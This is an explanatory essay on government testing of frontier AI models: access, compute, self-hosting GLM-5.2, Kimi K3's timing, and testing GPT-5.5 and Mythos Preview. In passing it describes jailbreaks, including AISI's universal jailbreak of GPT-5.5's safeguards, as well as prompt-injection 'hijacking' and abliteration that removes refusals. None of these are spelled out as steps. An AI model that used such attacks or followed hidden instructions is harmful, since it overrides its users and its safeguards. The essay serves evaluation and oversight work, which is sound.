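# Public compute and in-house capacity for governments' own tests of frontier AI

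## What a government needs in order to run its own test

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems currently available. A few companies build them and also do most of the testing of what they can do. Several governments now test the models too, for example to see whether they can break into computer systems or help someone make a chemical weapon. The United Kingdom does this through its AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), while the European Union has an AI Office with legal powers over developers. These bodies differ in size and authority, but they all face the practical difficulty that the model they want to examine usually sits on the servers of the company they are checking.

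### One test from start to finish

A model of this kind consists of weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets through training. Running the trained model to get outputs is called inference, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do it on their own machines. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. If the developer keeps the weights, the model is closed, and everyone else uses it by sending text to a service the developer controls and getting text back.

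One example of a test is a "capture the flag" challenge, a hacking puzzle in which someone hides a short string of text (the flag) in a computer system and the player must find and submit it. Inspect Evals' *InterCode* is a set of 78 such challenges from picoCTF, a hacking contest for students. It runs on Inspect, free test software that AISI wrote. In one challenge, the model is told only that it can read a file named unpackme.flag.py, that the flag is somewhere in that file, and what format the flag has.

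A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. The tester therefore puts it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts so that it can act as an agent. In the AI Security Institute's *Tutorial*, the model writes its reasoning and a command, and the scaffold runs the command in a sandbox (an isolated Linux machine where a bad command can do little damage) and returns the output to the model, which then writes its next command. In our example, the model would presumably start by printing the file and then, judging by the file's name, have to unpack something. The loop ends when the model submits the right flag or uses up its three attempts or 50 messages. Scoring takes no judgement because the software only checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag.

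In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.6% of the 78 challenges and GPT-5.1 solved 89.7%. When Google DeepMind first ran a version of this test, its best model, Gemini Ultra 1.0, solved 24 of 81, or 30%. Most of that difference must come from better models, but not necessarily all of it, because the two versions use slightly different sets of challenges and different tools. The older version gave the model only a command line, while the newer one has a more modern scaffold with a Python tool. Gemini 3 Pro has no score because many of its attempts had not finished after 40 minutes. In April 2026 the maintainers replaced the scaffold's basic loop because it could get stuck when a content filter kept stopping the model. They noted that the new loop might lead models to submit earlier.

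A score reflects both the model and the tester's setup. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the main methods: rewording the prompt, adjusting settings such as the randomness of the output, training the model further on similar tasks, getting around its safeguards, and improving the scaffold, which is the software built around the model. If the tester does this badly, a low score may reflect the tester's effort more than the model's limits. After its first year, AISI conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker might. A tester who tunes the scaffold on the same tasks used for scoring will overestimate the model, so AISI uses separate tasks for each.

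### What the tester depends on

A testing body needs five things, all of which appear in the puzzle test, and the first is access to the model. It can simply download an open-weight model. It can buy access to a closed one like any customer, but the model may then refuse dangerous requests, or a filter may block them, and the tester learns little about what the model can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore wants a "helpful only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse, as well as the ability to switch safeguards off and to train the model further. It also wants guarantees that the developer will not log its test questions. Only the developer of a closed model can grant these things, and it can stop granting them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. A government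 could fall back on open-weight models, but those are somewhat less capable. On cyber tasks, AISI found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

The testing body also needs hardware. A closed model runs on someone else's servers, so the testing body needs little more than machines for the sandboxes. In a self-hosted test, the testing body runs the model on hardware it owns or rents, so it has to provide the computing power itself. CAISI used both arrangements in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on rented cloud servers, and it accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services.

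Somebody also has to write the test's software and tasks. Organizations commonly borrow this material from one another. The puzzles above, for example, went from a student contest to an academic benchmark, then to Google DeepMind, then to Inspect Evals. But solutions to public puzzles circulate online and can end up in a model's training data, so a testing body has reason to write some tasks itself and keep them private.

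The fourth need is skilled staff and money to pay them. Even automated tests like the one above, which are relatively cheap, take AISI one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. If the results are worrying, AISI brings in specialists to probe the model by hand, or runs trials of whether people do better at a task with the model than with an internet search. This work can take several weeks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

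Finally, 93.6% means little without something to compare it with. The comparison can be another model, though access is again a problem if that model is closed, or it can be a person. The AI Security Institute's *Human Agent* explains that Inspect can give a person the same challenge, and that the person submits the flag by typing a command. The tester still has to decide how expert that person should be, how long they get, and whether they may use the internet.

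Having all five does not settle who may publish the results, so a testing body can run an excellent test that nobody outside government sees. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had received an informal request to report to a White House office.

This is why it doesn't help much to ask simply whether a test is independent. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the model itself and wrote one of the software tests, PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. The scaffold came from AISI's Inspect, a cyber test came from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, and two other tests came from OpenAI, whose model was in the comparison. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it does mean that CAISI depended on Z.ai for very little and on other parties for rather more.

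### Regulators and institutes

The EU AI Office is a regulator that oversees part of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). AISI and CAISI have no such law to rely on and test models by agreement with developers.

For AISI this was a deliberate choice. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator", will not declare any system safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI still cannot compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. AISI does not appear to want to become a regulator. *Towards technical best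 practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) says it does not wish to mandate requirements for developers.

The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025, a change that MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described as continuing its core mission. In 2026 it became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though its published tests carry the name CAISI. Its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests, according to NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The White House's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. A bill to establish the centre in law passed a House committee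 in June 2026, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Legal power mostly helps a government get access to models. A government that can order a company to give it access still needs staff who know how to test the model, and a test worth running.

### Where the testing bodies came from

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments continuously measure the abilities and effects of AI systems, much as they measure inflation or road traffic. Jess Whittlestone was at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark was at Anthropic, itself an AI developer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had set a precedent in 2019, when it tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found that many worked less well for some demographic groups.

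They wanted governments to do the central part of this work in-house. The results would then fit what policymakers needed, the public sector would gain people who understood the technology, and governments could reuse the tools and depend less on outsiders. Universities or companies could still do specialist jobs, as long as government set the aims and kept the core infrastructure. They predicted that if governments did nothing, the private sector would fund measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests.

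In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark imagined that governments would study only commercially available systems, with no more access than a standard customer gets. That would have spared governments the negotiations with developers that now take up much of their attention. It would also have ruled out testing models before release or testing the "helpful only" versions that AISI came to regard as essential.

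The UK moved first, setting up a taskforce in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. He found only one frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called for a neutral third party to develop tests, since otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". It also described the researchers the taskforce needed as some of the hardest people in the world to hire. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's founding paper acknowledged that its work would depend on talent, computing power and access to companies' models, and promised it priority use of public computers. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024).

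According to Caputo, the US government established its institute inside NIST that same autumn, the day after President Biden's executive order on AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten countries besides the UK, including France and Japan.

### Is it worth doing in-house?

The main argument for in-house capacity is that developers know far more about their models than governments do and have a stake in the test results. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed that most tests of advanced models took place inside the leading companies and that nobody outside could verify the results. Even an honest company can choose favourable tests or miss something. A developer's results can differ substantially from a government's. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's own software test it did significantly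 worse than the older Opus 4.6. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs purely on trust in an institution. Governments can also build tests using secret knowledge about weapons and attackers that they could hardly share with a company.

A second argument is that if every overseer uses the same test, an error in it reaches all of them. The changelog of Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, another set of hacking puzzles, records a small example. Until May 2026, one puzzle asked for an administrator's "password hash", a scrambled form of the password, when the correct answer was the password itself, so a model could have failed by following the instructions. I would not put too much weight on this argument, though, because more people look for errors in a shared test, and a government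 that works alone can make mistakes that nobody else catches.

The case against also starts from the fact that developers know their models best. They have worked with a model for months before an outsider sees it, and AISI itself asks for regular technical discussions with their staff before and during a test. Caputo, who favours building up government capacity, accepts that much of the leading work on testing will always happen inside the companies. He also warns that a state able to monitor AI closely could abuse that ability.

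A government could instead use the money and staff to require developers to report what they find. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, along with protection for whistleblowers, and warns that existing tests often miss important abilities. Even a good test is of limited use for making decisions, since AISI considers the science too young to certify a model as safe. A testing body can also do sound work that changes nothing because it has weak links to the parts of government that make the decisions, which Whittlestone and Clark saw as the natural way for their own proposal to fail.

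Mandatory reports still leave the original problem, however, because someone has to be able to check whether they are accurate. The capacity needed depends on the aim. A small team could repeat a sample of a developer's tests to check the reported results. Finding a dangerous ability that the developer missed would take considerably more people, computing power and access.

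## The US test of GLM-5.2: a downloaded model on the government's own servers

Z.ai, founded in Beijing in 2019 by researchers from Tsinghua University, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished testing it on 8 July. CAISI reports no help from Z.ai beyond what the company had already made public, which makes this the clearest example so far of a government testing a leading model without the developer's help.

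### Getting the model to run properly

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and loaded them onto cloud servers it controlled. It sent no questions to Z.ai's service or to the other companies that host the model. CAISI warns that tests through those services might give different results, especially on safeguards. A host could keep the test questions. It can also add filters or serve a slightly different version of the model, and an outsider sees only the text that comes back.

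CAISI tested the FP8 version of the model, in which each weight is rounded from 16 bits (a format called FP16) to 8. This halves the memory needed and usually reduces accuracy only slightly. CAISI chose this version because Z.ai appears to serve it to its own customers. It ran the model on three types of Nvidia GPU, the chips that do most AI computing: the H200, the B200 and the B300. It followed Z.ai's recommendations for settings such as the randomness of the output.

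A bad setting often makes a model somewhat worse without breaking it, so the tester can easily miss the mistake and report that the model is weak. CAISI therefore reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, and reproduced those scores. The tests were GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics contest for school students.

This check is sensible but narrow. Both tests consist of short questions, whereas GLM-5.2 did worst on long tasks as an agent. A fault in how the server handles tools might never show up in answers to science questions. The check also assumes that Z.ai reported its scores honestly. If the company had inflated them, CAISI would have seen a mismatch and probably looked for its own mistake first.

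For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it.

CAISI relied on Z.ai for the weights, the recommended settings, a prompt and some scores to check against. But Z.ai had already published all of them and could not take them back if it disliked the results.

### The tests and the scores

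CAISI ran nine tests of ability. For the tests where the model works as an agent, CAISI used the standard scaffold from AISI's Inspect software and set a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write. (A token is a chunk of text, on average a bit shorter than a word.) An agent rereads its whole history at every step, so the number of tokens it reads grows very quickly, and most are repeats. CAISI therefore weighted the count. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, new or repeated, adds another 0.02.

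Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens, reads 1 million new ones and, including rereading, reads 20 million in total. It has used 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens, just under the 1 million limit that CAISI set for its hacking puzzles and for PortBench. The limit for SWE-Bench Verified was 500,000, and on ExploitBench the model could send up to 300 messages. A larger budget can raise a score, so the results hold only for these limits.

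The table compares GLM-5.2's main scores, in percent, with those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
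| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| FrontierScience | Answer science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve school contest mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

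All four models scored 95% or more on two further mathematics tests, so those results are little help in ranking them. GLM-5.2 falls behind in hacking and software, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. It trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. One possible reason for the difference is that models may have trained on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but not on PortBench, which is private. Another is that SWE-Bench Verified has become too easy to separate good models from very good ones, and we can't determine from the scores alone which explanation is right.

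CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. It judged the model to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as capable in cyber as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

CAISI relied more on outside help for the comparison with closed models than for the rest of the work. It tested those models with their system-level safeguards (the filters around a model) switched off, which requires the developers' cooperation. All the models kept their trained refusals.

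The assessment is most useful in areas where Z.ai had published nothing, including cyber ability, safeguards and resistance to hijacking. To test safeguards, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model past its refusals. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building working attacks but don't mention harming anyone. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models. Hijacking means hiding instructions in an email or document so that an agent follows them instead of its user's instructions. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but attacks tailored to each model succeeded sooner against it than against the US models.

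CAISI could have gone further by testing an abliterated version of GLM-5.2, one whose weights have been edited to remove its refusals. Anyone with the weights can make this edit, and CAISI notes that the model is vulnerable to it. CAISI's results therefore show how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone, but a capable attacker would also edit the weights. It seems odd that CAISI hosted the model itself but left out a test that requires the weights.

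### Putting 35 models on one scale

To claim that GLM-5.2 resembles GPT-5.2, CAISI has to combine tests of very different difficulty, and not every model has taken every test. Examiners have the same problem when students sit different papers. They often solve it with item response theory, and CAISI borrowed the simplest version. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability p that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between the two:

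p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, the difference is 0 and p is 50%. The more ability exceeds difficulty, the closer p gets to 100%.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It becomes p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ), so adding a fixed amount to θ always multiplies the odds by the same factor. To multiply them by ten, θ has to rise by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.303. CAISI sets its scale so that this increase in θ equals 400 points, which makes one unit of θ about 174 points. The choice of 400 is a convention also used in chess ratings.

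A model rated 1,000 solves a task with a difficulty of 1,000 points half the time. A model rated 1,400 has odds of 10 to 1 on the same task, so it succeeds in 10 attempts out of 11, or 91%. At 1,800 the odds are 100 to 1 and the model succeeds 99% of the time, while a model rated 600 succeeds only 9% of the time. The same 400-point gain can therefore mean a large improvement (from 9% to 50%) or one that is hard to see (from 91% to 99%).

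The method can also compare models that were never run on the same test. Suppose model A solves 50% of an old test and model B solves 91%. Assuming all tasks in a test are equally hard, B is 400 points above A. On a newer test, B solves 50% and model C solves 91%, so C is 400 points above B and 800 above A. CAISI applies this method to 35 models and 15 benchmarks (the nine it ran on GLM-5.2 and six older ones), looking for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The method can also estimate missing results. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted only some of the hacking puzzles, and CAISI estimated from those that it would have solved 32% of the full set.

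The method's weak point is that it gives each model a single number. GLM-5.2 is level with Opus 4.8 on graduate-level science but well behind it on ExploitBench, and no value of θ can fit both results. Its overall rating therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind are included. CAISI partly addresses this by fitting a separate scale for cyber tasks, which is how GLM-5.2 can match a December model overall and a February model at hacking. But "similar to GPT-5.2" is still a rough summary, and a different mix of tests could easily shift the release date of the matching model by a month or two.

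### How much hardware it takes

The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.2 on hardware of its own choosing. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) gives the model's size as 750 billion parameters, or weights. In FP8 each takes up one byte, so the model needs 750 gigabytes (GB) of memory. A standard server holds eight H200s with 141 GB each, or 1,128 GB in total, which leaves 378 GB for the text the model is processing. Choosing FP8 halved the minimum hardware, because in FP16 the model would need 1,500 GB and a second server.

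GLM-5.2 can run on one server, though CAISI presumably used more to run thousands of tasks in three weeks. The running costs also look manageable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6. Both figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so its real costs may have differed.

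Other models are much bigger. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 2,800 GB and need three servers with eight H200s each. But the download is only 1,560 GB, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). That is about four and a half bits per parameter, so Moonshot must have stored most of the weights at lower precision than FP8. At that size, the model fits on two H200 servers, or on one server with eight of the newer B300s, which have 288 GB each.

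Kimi K3 is also divided into 896 parts called experts, and it uses only 16 of them for each token. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, because the next token may need a different 16.

All of this is feasible for a government, since even the largest open-weight models run on a few dozen GPUs at most. Setting them up does require expertise, particularly when a model is spread across several servers that have to exchange data constantly.

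### Kimi K3 and the problem of timing

A testing body can only download weights once they are public, which is too late for its results to influence the release. Governments did not wait for the public weights when they tested Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, dated 16 July 2026, announced that customers could use the model through the company's website and its API (which lets other software use the model), and promised the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July. 财联社's *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026) reported that the weights came out late in the evening of 27 July.

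So the two institutes cannot have used the public download. It is not entirely clear how they reached the model, because UK AISI / CAISI (2026) say only that they ran a limited set of tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They most likely used Moonshot's own API, which had been open to any customer for a week. Moonshot was also preparing other companies to host the model, and one of them might have provided access. An early copy of the weights seems less likely, because AISI had written shortly before that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were public.

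Whatever the route, the evidence is thinner than for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on one public benchmark, ExploitBench, with 41 tasks, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' ratings. Kimi K3 scored 32% there, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives an average of 76.2% for the top US models, which the institutes did not name. Those US models also managed to run any code they liked on the target in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 never did. (CAISI had given GLM-5.2 only 21.4% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier. Neither publication explains the difference, which is a reminder not to read much into two or three points.)

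The institutes also used The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Nobody defends the simulated network, but it is still an important finding that an open-weight model can sometimes complete the attack on its own. The institutes published this result four days before anyone could download the weights.

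The more thorough test does not seem to have followed. NIST updated the assessment on 12 August, and the page still describes the weights as forthcoming. AISI had posted no further test of Kimi K3 on its blog by late November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of a successor on 5 November.

A week is fast for these tests. CAISI took 36 days to publish its evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in late 2025. The GLM-5.2 evaluation took 31 days, though CAISI (2026) had finished the work nine days before publishing it. Some delays come after the technical work is done, and hosting the model in-house does not prevent them. In Just Security, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed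 inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leadership could not decide what to do with them.

### Four to seven months behind

Even a government that tests an open-weight model soon after its release isn't testing the most capable AI. AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, based on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might solve to those that require more than ten years of cybersecurity experience. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

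The seven-month figure comes from simulated network attacks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders at hacking, so DeepSeek's lag on long attacks is probably more than seven months. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulations than short tasks.

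Irregular found the same pattern. It placed GLM-5.2's cyber ability in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks, while the other three did better. CAISI's comparison with Opus 4.6 therefore seems right for short tasks and too generous for long ones. CAISI used no simulated networks in its GLM-5.2 assessment, so its tests were unlikely to show this difference. Open weights were an advantage here because three organisations could run different tests on the same model, and the differences between their results were informative.

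The gap appears to be shrinking. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. Estimates for AI in general are similar. CAISI's comparison with GPT-5.2 implies about six months, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a figure of four months from Mozilla.

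How much the lag matters depends on what a government wants to know. If it is worried about criminals using open-weight models, the lag does not weaken the evidence, because criminals can download GLM-5.2 itself. AISI sees the lag as a few months in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available to everyone, without safeguards and with no way to withdraw them.

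A self-hosted test is a poor substitute for testing closed models, though. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. A government that could test only open-weight models would have seen no sign of this in June, when the best of them had just matched the closed models of February. AISI also warns that its estimate of the lag does not predict how long open-weight models will take to match the April jump. Measuring the lag requires good tests of closed models, so a government that tested only open-weight models would not know how out of date its evidence was.

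### Renting the servers

CAISI's "own" servers were cloud machines owned by another company. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published a notice in February 2026, *AI Model Hosting and Inference*, asking which companies could host open-weight models for CAISI. CAISI wanted new models running within the first few business days after release, and a checklist to confirm that the company was serving them correctly. It also wanted the provider to keep no data from the tests and to let it increase its use quickly without reserving capacity in advance.

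That last request helps explain why a testing body would rent GPUs. Such a body needs a lot of computing power for a few weeks after each big release and much less in between, so its own GPUs would often sit idle. The speed NIST asked for also seems realistic, since several commercial hosts, including Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks, announced support for Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out.

But if a company hosts the model and CAISI only sends it questions, CAISI has to trust the company's set-up, as it would have to trust Z.ai's if it used Z.ai's own service. NIST revised the notice on 10 March to ask for direct access to GPUs, on which CAISI could run whatever it liked, and for raw prompting, which both reduce this problem. Raw prompting lets the tester control the exact text that the model receives, whereas a hosting service normally wraps each message in a template that marks who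 is speaking. All the equipment and data would have to stay in the United States.

NIST expected to ask for price quotations by the end of March and to award a contract by the end of June. It does not appear to have published either a request for quotations or an award. CAISI had GPUs when it tested GLM-5.2 in June and July, but it does not name the provider. It may have used an existing contract, or NIST may have made the purchase without a public notice.

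Relying on a cloud company still makes CAISI much less dependent than relying on a developer would. Many companies rent out GPUs, and CAISI can take the weights to another one if the first raises its prices or pulls out. The main worry is that some of the largest cloud companies have invested in the US developers whose models CAISI compares with Chinese ones. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. A company that only rents out the machines would find it hard to skew a result without CAISI noticing, especially if CAISI first checks that it can reproduce known scores, but it would be easier for a company that also runs the model.

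## Testing closed models on the developer's servers

A testing body can switch cloud companies, but it can get a closed model only from the developer. In 2026 AISI and CAISI tested the two models behind the April jump in hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, under their voluntary agreements with developers.

### What the developers agreed to provide

On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its agreements with two other US developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI can test models before and after release, and that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some on unreleased models. AISI has similar arrangements. It expanded a partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft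 on 5 May 2026.

Testers usually reach the model through a cloud-based interface, much as paying customers do, but they can also use models not yet on sale and versions that customers never get.

According to the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, the company gave both institutes two checkpoints (saved versions of the model's weights). One was a "representative launch checkpoint" and the other refused fewer requests for help with hacking. CAISI's experts used the launch version and switched to the other when the launch version refused a request.

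Reducing the refusals changes the model itself, while the system-level safeguards are separate software. For GPT-5.5, a fast classifier flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a second model then blocks the answers it classifies as too risky. OpenAI runs both, so only OpenAI can switch them off. Anthropic later released one model in two versions. It describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 as the version for a few trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

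### What the tests found

Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports that the model failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site. It got stuck in the site's ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

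GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of the expert puzzles on a single attempt, but the margin of error (±16 points) is too wide to rank it against Mythos Preview. With five attempts per puzzle, it solved 90.5%, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4.

CAISI was less impressed with GPT-5.5. The model beat earlier GPT models on CAISI's puzzles and on a test of finding software flaws, but when CAISI's experts worked with it by hand, they saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. The two institutes had the same kinds of access, so the difference in their findings probably comes from their tests and their experts. CAISI's findings appear in OpenAI's system card, so the developer wrote the published summary of a government test of its own product.

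### Is it the right model, with the right settings?

A developer may keep training a model after testing begins. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview under the same product name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A government that relied only on the first test would have concluded that the model could not complete Cooling Tower.

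The obvious check is to repeat the test on the public product after release, but ten attempts are too few to settle much. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and the older one in three of ten. If the two were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. So the doubled success rate could be luck, although the Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. OpenAI's system card gives GPT-5.5 one success in ten on The Last Ones, while AISI later reported three in ten. Neither organisation explains the difference, which could easily be luck.

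Comparing log-probabilities would be a much stronger check that the public model is the one that was tested. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and two different sets of weights will almost always give different numbers for the same prompt. A tester could record these numbers for a few dozen prompts before release and compare them with the public product's numbers afterwards, allowing for small variations between machines. But the developer would have to expose the numbers both before release and in the public product. A mismatch would also show only that something had changed, and the tester would still have to find out whether the change mattered.

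A developer seems unlikely to deliberately serve a weaker model to a government, since many employees would have to keep quiet about it. Honest mistakes are a more realistic worry, and one affected the GPT-5.5 test. AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

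OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak its other outside testers had found and verified, but it does not say whether AISI's method still worked. AISI could have tried it on the public product after release, like anyone else, but the result would have come too late to affect the launch.

A tester can check for this kind of problem by sending the same set of requests every day and looking for changes in the answers. This should reveal a missing filter quickly, but it could miss a subtler change, such as a lower limit on how long the model may reason. The check works better if the developer shows what its filters decided about each request, because the tester can then tell a blocked answer from a refusal by the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given AISI and CAISI this kind of detail in the past, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models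 for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The check is fairly good at detecting faults, but only the developer can fix them.

### Keeping the questions secret

A developer's server has to read a test question to answer it. AISI asks developers not to log its questions, but it cannot see whether they comply. It can write fresh tasks of similar difficulty and see whether the developer's next model does suspiciously better on the old ones. This is probably the weakest of all the checks. It might reveal, months later, that the developer had trained on the questions, but not that an employee had read them, and it is hard to write two equally difficult sets of tasks.

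Security experts also have good reasons to want more logging. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, ran a taskforce on how outsiders can test closed models safely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends that developers and evaluators log and review test sessions, and that developers look for unusual patterns in the questions. These measures help to catch anyone trying to copy the model, but they also leave a record of the test.

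A government could hardly accept such a record if its test questions drew on secret knowledge about weapons. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, though NIST does not say where the model runs or who holds the weights. AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards with malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied, so it did not need to keep them secret from the company, but this meant the developer chose the questions.

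### What a look at the weights would add

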